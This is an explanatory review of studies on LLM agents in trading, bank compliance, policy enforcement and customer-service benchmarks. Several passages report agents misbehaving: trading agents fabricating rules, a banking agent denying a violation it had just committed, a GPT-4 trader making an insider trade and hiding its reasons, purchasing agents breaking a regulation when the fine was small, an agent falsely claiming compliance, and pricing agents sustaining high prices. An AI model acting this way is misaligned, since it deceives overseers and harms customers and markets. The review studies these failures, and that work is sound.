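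Beating the market is different from having alpha, which is return beyond what market exposure explains. In one run, GPT-6 Sol at its second-highest effort setting had only 5% of its money in stocks on average. The market returned 17.1%, so that exposure would explain roughly 0.05 × 17.1% = 0.9 points of return, yet the agent made 8.6%. In a factor regression, the rest might look like timing skill, but it could also come from being in the market on a few lucky days. Qian and colleagues ran each setting only once.

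The programs had some ability to rank stocks. But for six of the nine models, the stocks in the second or third tenth of the ranking did best, and returns fell towards the top, where the software was buying.

Qian and colleagues work for Einsia AI, which lists its own trading strategy on the leaderboard with a 93% gain for 2024. Because the company designed both the test and the strategy, that figure is weaker evidence than the comparison among models.

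### 3,505 accounts with real money

Backtests can't show how people use trading agents or what happens when thousands of them trade together. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their company, DX Research Group, built and operates. They have little reason to exaggerate losses, but they have an interest in their main conclusion, that the software around a model matters more than the model, because they make that software.

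The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, set five sliders for preferences such as risk and trade size, and could write a strategy in their own words. One model, Qwen3-235B, traded 12 memecoins (highly speculative tokens) for every account. At each turn it chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Software outside the model enforced limits on trade size and price.

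Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its money. Owners withdrew 92% of the total they had deposited, so some accounts must have gained a lot or risked very little. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% (1 ÷ 0.977² − 1) before an agent could buy and sell it without a loss.

The agents also tended to make similar trades at the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of them bought a token called FEET within one hour. They could not message each other, but they ran on the same model and saw the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Of the 908 accounts that bought FEET on the day it launched, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those were losing money.

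Trading agents sometimes invented reasons for their trades. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found before launch that agents cited invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of sales. Rewording the prompt cut this to 3%. Small changes to the prompt generally had surprisingly large effects. Moving one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of decisions that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. In the live event, fabrications still appeared in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later.

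Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to pick winners. This was not an experiment, and people who write precise instructions may also know more about trading.

### Leverage that ignored volatility

The second fleet, DXAP, began in June 2026 and traded perpetuals, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Between 91 and 117 agents were active at a time. Most traded with $10,000 of simulated money at live prices, and a small part of the fleet used real money.

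Perpetuals allow leverage. At 5× leverage, a $1,000 deposit controls a $5,000 position, so a 1% fall in price costs 5% of the deposit. After a fall of nearly 20%, the exchange closes the position to protect itself, which traders call liquidation. A careful trader uses less leverage when prices are jumpy. To keep the typical gain or loss the same:

*new leverage = old leverage × old volatility ÷ new volatility*

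Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving each hour. The fourth column shows the formula's results, starting from 5× in the calmest group.

| Group | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Median leverage | Leverage for equal risk | Liquidated | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | 5.0× | 5.0× | 0.7% | −10.6 |
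| Second | 49.2 | 5.0× | 3.1× | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| Third | 70.3 | 5.0× | 2.2× | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| Fourth | 93.9 | 5.0× | 1.6× | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| Fifth | 121.8 | 5.0× | 1.3× | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| Wildest | 175.2 | 5.0× | 0.9× | 4.3% | −98.2 |

Each agent used the same leverage everywhere, based mainly on the user's risk slider and any figure in the written strategy. Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they caused 74% of gross losses.

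Barton and colleagues tried to fix this by having agents calculate and state how far the price could fall before liquidation. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but still chose the same size. Those that stated the distance were liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time compared with 1.2%. The researchers think stating it was a sign of an aggressive trade, and nothing suggests that it caused the extra liquidations.

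If an agent states only the distance to liquidation, the number might also not help because it doesn't show how likely the price is to move that far. At 5× leverage, the distance is always close to 20%, whatever the asset. That is about 65 times a typical hourly move in the calmest group of assets and about 11 times in the most volatile group.

Automatic exits looked more promising. The researchers estimate that closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by 39 basis points per position, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable. Exit orders can also fail to reach the exchange. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without protection.

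Over one recent week, 15% of DXAP agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders. Up to July 26, the agents together lost $217,000 after fees at a standard rate, and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees were not the main cause of their losses. The simulation made trading easier for the agents by filling orders instantly at the current price and liquidating positions later than the real exchange would.

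A better model might not have changed much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the fleet with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models. On average, each model fell short of the best achievable result by 263 to 264 basis points. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 to run, compared with $8.25 for the cheaper Qwen model.

### Good forecasts, losing trades

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. One might expect language models to do well here, since the task is mostly reading and forecasting.

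An agent has to be more accurate than the market, however, and by enough to cover its costs. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replay trading on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. An order that fills immediately pays a fee of:

*fee = 0.07 × price × (1 − price)*

The fee at a price of 50 cents is 1.75 cents. Suppose an agent correctly believes that an event has a 53% chance. Buying at 50 cents gives an expected profit of 53 − 50 − 1.75 = 1.25 cents. If the cheapest seller wants 52 cents, the agent should expect to lose about 0.75 cents, even though its forecast is better than the market's.

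Arora and Malpani's language-model agent lost 2.77%, while a simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%. This is weak evidence because they tested four events, one of which produced nearly all of the rule's profit, and their agent used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, old model.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) is a better test. It gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, with no human intervention. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money, according to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which also cites a benchmark where frontier models matched the market's probabilities but still didn't break even. Matching the market is a respectable result for a forecaster, but it gives a trader no profit to cover fees.

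### What each kind of test can show

Every simulation has to assume a price at which orders fill, and the assumption can change which agent looks best. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, had five language models and seven standard strategies trade invented price histories under six sets of assumptions. A purchase fills at:

*price = close × (1 + half the spread + 0.02% + κ × share of volume + 0.1 × (high − low) ÷ close)*

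The spread is the gap between buying and selling prices, and κ sets how much a large order moves the market. Suppose a stock closes at $100 after trading in a $3 range. A small order fills at about $100.32, or $100.42 if the spread is 0.2%. It fills at $100.02 under the most favourable assumptions, which drop the last term. The realistic settings also delay each order by at least one period.

Xue ranked the twelve traders by Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility), once under favourable assumptions and once under the default realistic ones. In calm markets, the two rankings ordered about 6 of the 66 possible pairs of traders differently, an agreement of 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the same order. In volatile markets, they ordered about 26 pairs differently, an agreement of 0.21. The top five were all standard strategies under the favourable assumptions, but four of the top five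 were language models under the realistic ones.

Neither ranking shows that one group trades better. The volatile test had two assets and twelve decisions, and its uncertainty range ran from 0.00 to 0.52. With ten assets and eleven of the traders, agreement rose to 0.85. The assumption about how orders are filled could determine the winner mainly in short contests between closely matched agents.

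Live tests avoid some of these problems but have others of their own.

| Test | Main strength | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Researchers can repeat it across many markets and random seeds | Early news, the model's memory and assumed fills |
| Live prices, simulated money | The future hasn't happened yet, so nothing can leak | Assumed fills, and a single run of each day |
| Live prices, real money | Fees, failed orders and losses are real | A single run of each day, often over a short period |

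In *Prediction Arena*, live orders often failed because nobody would trade at the agent's price, while simulated orders always went through. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, which gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures, so their orders could also go unfilled. Many studies combine live and simulated results. *The Control Layer*, for example, analyses 2,627 positions, of which only 483 involved real orders.

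*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) shows how unstable a live ranking can be. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, traded US stocks and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for 30 days. The researchers repeated the contest with different features added to the agents, such as extra tools or a long-term memory. During each contest, pairs of models swapped places 19 to 29 times in the ranking by returns, and 0 to 8 times in the ranking by how well they used the added feature. Scores for feature use are more useful for finding faults, but they rely partly on an AI judge and could be stable without being correct.

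### Following rules without an edge

The most encouraging result for people who want to use trading agents is that an instruction reduced one agent's stock holdings. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of the account in cash when the market was uncertain or "risk-off". The share in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the largest drop from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

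The rule made the account safer but did not make the agent a better investor. Returns did not change measurably, and an instruction to always hold 30% in cash had much the same effect. That simpler version gained 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 and gave up 21.4 in 2020. An owner who wants less risk may welcome this tradeoff, but could get it by moving money out of the account.

Zhao and colleagues found agents less reliable at following rules. They checked each decision against firm limits, and the five models passed between 61% and 89% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed 68% of its checks and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 88%, but both returned about 5.7%, so an owner who looked only at returns would have missed the difference.

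A common failure was exceeding the limit on how much of the account a single asset could make up. The agents often knew the rule but miscalculated how large the holding would be after an order. Suppose the limit is 25%, and an agent that held 18% yesterday orders another 6%. It expects to reach 24%, but if the price has risen and the old holding now makes up 20% of the account, the order brings the total to 26%.

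These findings are compatible because Wang measured an average change in behaviour, while Zhao and colleagues counted individual breaches. A model can follow an instruction on average over a year and still break it on many days. It can also follow an outdated instruction, as when one DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted. Firm limits therefore belong in ordinary code, as they do for payments.

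The language model's contribution is less clear. In rta-bench-1 the prompt already labelled the market as uncertain or risk-off, so a few lines of code could have applied the cash rule perfectly for almost nothing. Wang suggests that owners supply the edge themselves, such as private data or a signal they have tested, and leave the agent to carry out the plan. A model would be worth its cost if the plan required reading, such as selling when a company's filings reveal a particular kind of trouble. The cash rule did not test that ability, and the agent had no obvious profit to gain by disobeying it, unlike an agent given an inside tip.

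## Doing compliance work and obeying rules

Doing compliance work and obeying rules are separate abilities. A bank can give an agent a compliance task, such as checking whether a new customer is on a sanctions list. It can also give an agent other work, such as trading shares or answering customers, and expect it to follow the law and the bank's policy while doing it. An agent could be good at spotting other people's violations and still trade on an inside tip when that earned more money.

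### A customer check, step by step

Banks have to know who their customers are, so that criminals and people under sanctions can't use their accounts. When a small importer of coffee machines applies for an account, the check has six steps:

1. **Identity:** The bank confirms that the company exists and that its directors are who they claim to be.
2. **Ownership:** It finds the people who ultimately own or control the company, sometimes through a chain of other companies.
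3. **Sanctions lists:** Software compares each name with official lists of people and firms that the bank must not serve.
4. **Adverse news:** An analyst looks for reports that link these people to fraud, corruption or other crimes.
5. **Risk score:** The bank combines these findings with facts such as the company's country and line of business.
6. **Decision or referral:** The bank opens the account, refuses it or sends the case to an investigator.

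Most of this work is searching, reading and comparing, which suits a language model. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that banks traditionally collected information about customers when they joined and rarely updated it. An agent that is cheap to run could repeat the check far more often.

### Why the review queue fills up

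Very few customers are on a sanctions list, so even accurate software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, 20 of whom are on a list. The software flags all 20, along with 2% of everyone else:

*share of alerts that are real = 20 ÷ (20 + 0.02 × 99,980) ≈ 1%*

The software correctly clears 98% of innocent customers, yet staff must read about 2,000 false alerts to find 20 real ones. At five minutes each, that takes about 170 hours. Transaction monitoring has the same problem. Nie and colleagues cite false-positive rates above 95% for traditional rules, and confirmed suspicious cases make up less than 1% of transactions.

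An agent could clear false alerts before they reach staff. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested this with the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the lists, with names and birth dates altered in ways a Turkish bank might encounter. Three models that a bank could run on its own computers read each alert and a written policy. The policy let them clear an alert only if the birth date clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly different. For comparison, a simple program applied only the birth-date rule.

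The next table applies the measured error rates to the imaginary bank.

| Who reads the alerts first | False alerts left for staff | Listed people wrongly cleared, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,000 | 0 |
| Date program | 361 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 249 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 104 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 0.31 |

With Gemma, staff would review about 350 fewer alerts than with the date program, but roughly one in four banks using it would serve someone on a sanctions list. A single miss can break the law, so many banks would reject that tradeoff. Banks' real figures would also differ, because Huyut chose the mix of similar names and conflicting dates.

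These rates leave out 21 listed people to whom Huyut's software had given the wrong birth dates by mistake. Under a safety test that Huyut had fixed in advance, a model could miss up to two percentage points more of the listed people than the date program did. All three models passed with the 21 people included, but none passed without them. The error was discovered because the date program had missed people it should not have been able to miss.

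The models made different errors. DeepSeek treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this. Most of Gemma's errors came from treating variants in spelling or word order as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen judged the name and date correctly but still cleared the alert. Ordinary code can compare dates without error and catch decisions that contradict the model's findings. Huyut therefore suggests using the model only to compare names and code for the rest, but has not tested that combination.

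The matching software missed far more people, before any model reviewed an alert. It found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". A second search method, based on similarity of meaning and form, raised this to 74%. Language models could help with matching too. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests how well systems judge whether two records describe the same person or firm. Language models got 98–99% right, while a set of rules got 91.3%. But comparing 100,000 customers with 7,103 list entries would take about 710 million such judgments, so a cheaper filter would still have to narrow down the pairs first.

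### Searching the news

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent built for the fourth step of the check. The agent searches the web for a name and opens the top ten results. For each page, a model scores from 0 to 1 whether the page describes a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activities are. The model then gives one overall score for doing business with that person.

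| Average score for | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Holders of public office | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The average scores separate the two extreme groups well, but a bank needs to know how many innocent people would trigger a review. The paper gives no sample sizes, cut-off score or false-positive rate. If 2% of clean names scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.018, which would look excellent in this table, but the imaginary bank would have another 2,000 false alerts.

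The extreme groups were also easy to tell apart. Searches for prolific researchers mostly return research, while searches for people under sanctions probably return the sanctions notice, which the bank would already have found in the third step. News searches should be most useful for people on regulators' watchlists, many of whom have received fines, bans or warnings, yet that group's average score was below 0.2. The agent's identity check is also too weak, because it only tests whether a page describes somebody with the customer's name. A namesake's fraud conviction could therefore count against the customer.

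### Reporting suspicions and following the money

When a US bank detects suspicious activity, it generally has 30 days to file a report with the government. The hardest part is the written account of who did what, when and how. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first asked general models to write these accounts. In complex cases, the models invented interactions and transactions, and correcting these errors took as much time as the automated drafting had saved. They then divided the work among several agents. One identifies the likely type of crime, others examine evidence such as payment patterns and locations, one writes a draft, and another checks it against the data. A human investigator edits the result.

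Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts. The paper reports time savings of 61%, but nobody timed the work, so the actual savings are unknown. The researchers got the 61% by converting the investigators' average efficiency rating, 3.06 out of 5, into a percentage. That rating is almost exactly the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. Completeness was rated 3.52, so the drafts seem to be a usable start.

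Some investigations involve following stolen money through thousands of accounts. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025. An agent starts with a few known transfers, looks up others for at most 50 rounds, and submits a list of those it considers part of the case. With GPT-6 Astra, an average of 80.8% of the submitted transfers belonged to the case, and the agent found 59.7% of the transfers it should have found.

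The agent did much worse on the three largest cases. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, for example, it submitted 2,085 transfers, 94% of them correct, but the answer key had 199,518. An investigator who checked a sample of the agent's list would find few mistakes and could easily miss that 99% of the transfers were missing. In the Bitpoint case, the agent found 94% of the relevant transfers but included so many unrelated ones that only 7.6% of its list was correct. Fu and colleagues ran each case once, and their answer key includes some transfers that hardly matter. In one case, the agent saw 193 relevant transfers and left them out, but 192 of them had moved no money.

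### What banks may leave to an agent

An EU regulation that applies from July 10, 2027 lets banks use AI in customer checks. But according to Huyut, decisions such as accepting or refusing a customer must be "subject to meaningful human intervention", and the customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the result. If clearing an alert counts as such a decision, the agent's main benefit becomes a legal problem, because the agent removes people from the decisions in which a listed person could be missed.

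Huyut recommends that staff review a sample of the cleared alerts. But if Gemma wrongly cleared one listed person among about 2,000 alerts, staff who checked 200 at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding the error. They would do better to concentrate on the riskier alerts, such as those Gemma cleared on the grounds that the names were different.

US bank regulators revised their guidance on testing models in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI, as Huyut notes in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026). A bank that uses an agent for compliance work therefore has less official direction on how to test it than on how to test an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

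### When the account holder is an agent

An agent that pays from its user's bank account adds little difficulty to identity checks, because the bank has already checked the user. But anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check and give an agent the key. Mao and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only gives advice to one that manages money towards broad goals without approval for each transaction. At the highest level, it is unclear whether a bank or seller should check the identity of the person who put money in the wallet, the company that runs the agent, the developer who wrote it, or all three.

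As in the ownership step of a customer check, a bank could start by looking for whoever controls the agent or profits from it. When the customer is a company, banks in many countries identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it, or the senior managers if nobody does. But the platform Virtuals Protocol already lets people own agents jointly through digital tokens. If a thousand people each own 0.1% of an agent, nobody reaches the threshold, and the agent has no managers. The best remaining candidate may be whoever can change the agent's instructions or shut it down, even if that person owns none of it.

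ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets others verify which agent they are dealing with and lets an owner limit or revoke the agent's spending. A seller could use it to recognise an agent that had paid reliably before, but someone under sanctions could also run an agent with a valid identity and a good payment record. If that agent bought data with x402, the seller could check its wallet address against lists of sanctioned wallets, but a new wallet would not be on them.

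### Three ways to apply a written policy

An agent whose main job isn't compliance usually gets its rules from a written policy. The developer can put the policy in the prompt, check each tool call against it, or use it to guide the whole conversation.

The simplest place to put the rules is the agent's prompt. In Huyut's banking test, four open models served customers of a simulated bank in 3,120 short conversations, under rules based mostly on EU law. The agents broke a rule in 9.6% of conversations when the prompt contained the whole policy and in 11.5% when they had to search for the relevant rules, though that difference could be due to chance. Having a second copy of the same model review every message and account change beforehand cut the violation rate to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests.

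A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents tends to make the same mistakes. The bank's customers could cancel a credit agreement within 14 days, and the agents often miscounted the days, which a line of code could count correctly every time. The agents handled two thirds of these cases correctly, with or without the reviewer.

In 26% of the conversations with a violation, the agent also denied what it had just done. Typically it processed a late cancellation and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed. The customer's second message was scripted and assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of these denials. A manager who read only the conversation would still have recorded a correct refusal, so banks need to check the log of tool calls.

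*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model once, to turn the policy into fixed rules. Ordinary code then applies the rules before each tool call. The model's first drafts were often unusable. For example, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the tools for looking up the user, so nobody could be authenticated. The software therefore tests every rule before use, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for an airline's policy because of such defects.

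With the finished rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. The airline's starting figure assumes a strict reading of when the agent needs the customer's confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, but this did not reduce the share of tasks it completed.

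A check on tool calls can come too late if the policy also governs what happens earlier. A telephone company may require an agent to diagnose a fault, explain a fix and confirm that it worked, all without changing the customer's account. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, handle such policies as follows:

1. Before the agent starts work, a model turns the policy into a map of steps, with a condition for completing each one.
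2. After every customer message, a separate model, the verifier, reads the conversation and finds the first incomplete step.
3. The verifier tells the agent what that step requires.
4. If the agent tries to change an account too early, the software removes the tool call and the verifier gives new guidance.

Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. They compared PolicyGuide with the agent alone and with their earlier system, PolicyGuard, which checks only attempts to change an account. The table gives pass^4, the chance that the agent succeeds in all four attempts at a task.

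| Policy | Agent alone | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide helped most with the telecom policy, where 54% of the requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two policies. The retail gain could be due to chance. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, giving the agent the map without the verifier raised pass^4 from 25% to only 32.5%, while the full system reached 67.5%.

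PolicyGuide is worse than PolicyGuard at stopping an agent that keeps trying to break the rules. On airline tasks that required a refusal, PolicyGuard succeeded in all four attempts at every task, while PolicyGuide did so on 91.7% of tasks. PolicyGuide also blocks only once per customer message, so a forbidden call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation. A bank could use it to guide the conversation and rely on fixed code to block forbidden payments.

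### When breaking a rule pays

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran a simulation in which GPT-4, now several generations old, traded shares under pressure from a manager. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) recounts that the agent made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager. Strongly worded prohibitions made this less common but did not eliminate it.

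Okamoto and colleagues tested 12 newer models as a purchasing assistant. A state regulation requires environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. An agent that cared only about money would break the rule whenever:

*saving > chance of a fine × size of the fine*

The saving is $2,400. If the fine is also $2,400 and the chance of getting it is 10%, the expected fine is only $240.

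When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models always complied. When the prompt added that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 34% of trials and Gemma 4 31B in 48%, while five models still always complied. Gemini returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. Some models seem to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the law. A company may get better compliance by leaving the size of the fine out of the prompt.

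Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. These totals understate how well the agents followed the rules, because one of the three wordings told them that certification was "not mandatory", and choosing the cheap supplier after reading that is hardly a violation.

An urgent deadline had the largest effect, cutting every model's compliance to 9% or less when the prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned the small fine. In Huyut's banking test, pressure raised violations only from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could be chance. That pressure was milder (an impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets), and the bank's rules were plain commands. Clear wording probably explains part of the difference, but it does not fully prevent violations. Most models in the purchasing test still broke the regulation under deadlines after an added instruction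 to obey all laws whatever the user asked.

Unlike the GPT-4 trader, the purchasing agents rarely hid what they were doing. They mentioned the regulation in 96% of their violations, often while explaining why they were overriding it. A supervisor who read their messages could catch most of these cases before the order went out.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) tested current frontier models as traders. The prompt contained the market's rules, and software rejected any order that broke them or that the account could not cover. On average, it rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Astra's caution lowered its average, because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions and those sessions counted as having no rejections. The software rejected 14.6% of Astra's orders when its instructions called for an aggressive style and 3.2% when they called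 for a conservative one.

Some of these mistakes were innocent, since the prompt left out details that the software used, but others were not. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and said the order complied with every rule. Such explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Claude Fable approved more of the forbidden orders when it saw the trader's reasoning, and fewer when its instructions told it to check the rules explicitly. A reviewing model should probably see the order and the rules, but not the trader's reasoning.

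### High prices without an agreement

Agents that set prices can harm buyers without breaking any instruction. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that agents running on GPT-4 also reached high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went.

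Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. For example, two shops buy coffee grinders for $40 each and split 100 customers a day evenly. If both charge $70, each earns $1,500 a day. If one cuts its price to $69, it wins every customer and earns $2,900, a gain of $1,400. But if the other shop responds and both end up at $45, each earns only $250 a day, $1,250 less than before. Two days at that price cost the first shop more than it gained, so an agent that expects a price war has a reason to keep the price at $70.

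Real markets have more sellers, changing costs and customers who can go elsewhere, all of which make high prices harder to maintain. But if many shops use the same model, their agents may respond to one another more predictably than human managers would.

### From simulations to deployed agents

In all these experiments, researchers designed the temptation. The results show that a model can break a rule in a given situation and which pressures make this more likely. How often deployed agents break rules also depends on how often they face such situations and whether other software or a person would stop them. If an agent breaks a rule in 60% of tempting cases, but only one purchase in 1,000 is tempting, it breaks the rule in 0.06% of purchases, which is still about 600 violations a year for a company that makes a million purchases.

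## Succeeding every time, not only once

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle exchanges. Each correct exchange saves $5 of staff time, and each wrong one costs $40 in postage and refunds. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time loses the shop $1,750 over 1,000 exchanges, and the shop breaks even only at a success rate of about 89%.

The average also doesn't show whether the shop can work around the agent's failures. Imagine an agent that always gets clothing exchanges right and always gets electronics wrong. If half the exchanges are clothing and half are electronics, its success rate is 50%, but the shop can send electronics to its staff and save $2,500 on the rest. An agent that gets each kind of exchange right half the time has the same average, but the shop would have to check all of its work.

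### Counting repeated success

Researchers use pass^k to measure how consistently an agent succeeds. It is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Agent | One attempt | All of four attempts (pass^4) | At least one of four (pass@4) |
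|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |

Programmers can use pass@k because they can test four drafts of a program and keep one that works, but a shop can't choose among four refunds after issuing them.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c:

*pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

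C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, which is too high on average because squaring also pairs each attempt with itself. If n equals k, the estimate is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

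### Checking the database instead of the conversation

In June 2024 Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The name is pronounced "tau-bench" and stands for tool, agent and user. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

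In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The agent has to explain that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then return the bottle because the customer prefers whichever saves more.

When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The wording can vary from run to run, but the customer's instructions and the policy allow only one correct final state. Scoring this way is fast and mostly objective, but it can miss some policy violations. For example, an agent still passes if it returns the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation.

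In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every failure independent, the share solved on all eight would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which mistakes make an attempt fail. It compared the number of state-changing actions in each run with the number in a correct solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. An 80% chance of success would therefore fall to about 14% after one extra or missing state-changing action, but only to about 76% after one extra or missing lookup.

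Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because an unwanted cancellation alters the database that the software checks and an unnecessary search does not. But the same is true of a real airline's records. State-changing actions also made up only 14–18% of all steps, so Cuadron and colleagues had the agent ask for confirmation before these actions and reminded it of the relevant rules. Together with trimming the conversation history, this raised one Qwen model's success rate on the retail tasks by about 11% in relative terms.

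### What τ² and τ³ added

In the original benchmark, only the agent could change anything. Sierra's *𝜏²-bench*, released in June 2025, includes a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too (*MUA-RL*, 2025). A technical-support agent may need the customer to change a setting on their own phone, so it has to give clear instructions and find out whether the customer followed them.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* followed in March 2026, correcting many of the older tasks and adding voice calls and a banking domain. In the voice tests, the simulated customer has an accent, interrupts and may call from a noisy café on a poor connection. Text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks, compared with about 54% for those that do not. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clean sound and 26–38% in realistic conditions. Many failed at the start, when they misheard a name or email address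 and could not verify the customer's identity.

### Banking with 698 documents

The airline and retail agents receive their whole policy at the start, but a bank's rules are usually spread over many documents, and some contradict what a customer would expect. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built τ-Banking, the banking domain in *τ-Knowledge*, to test agents under these conditions. It has 97 tasks and 698 documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can learn about 51 others only by finding them in the documents.

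In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an agent fails if it handles the requests in the order they arrive. In another, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting had the best score, 25.5%. When agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7%, so poor searching explains only part of the difficulty. With all 698 documents in the prompt, the best score was about 12%.

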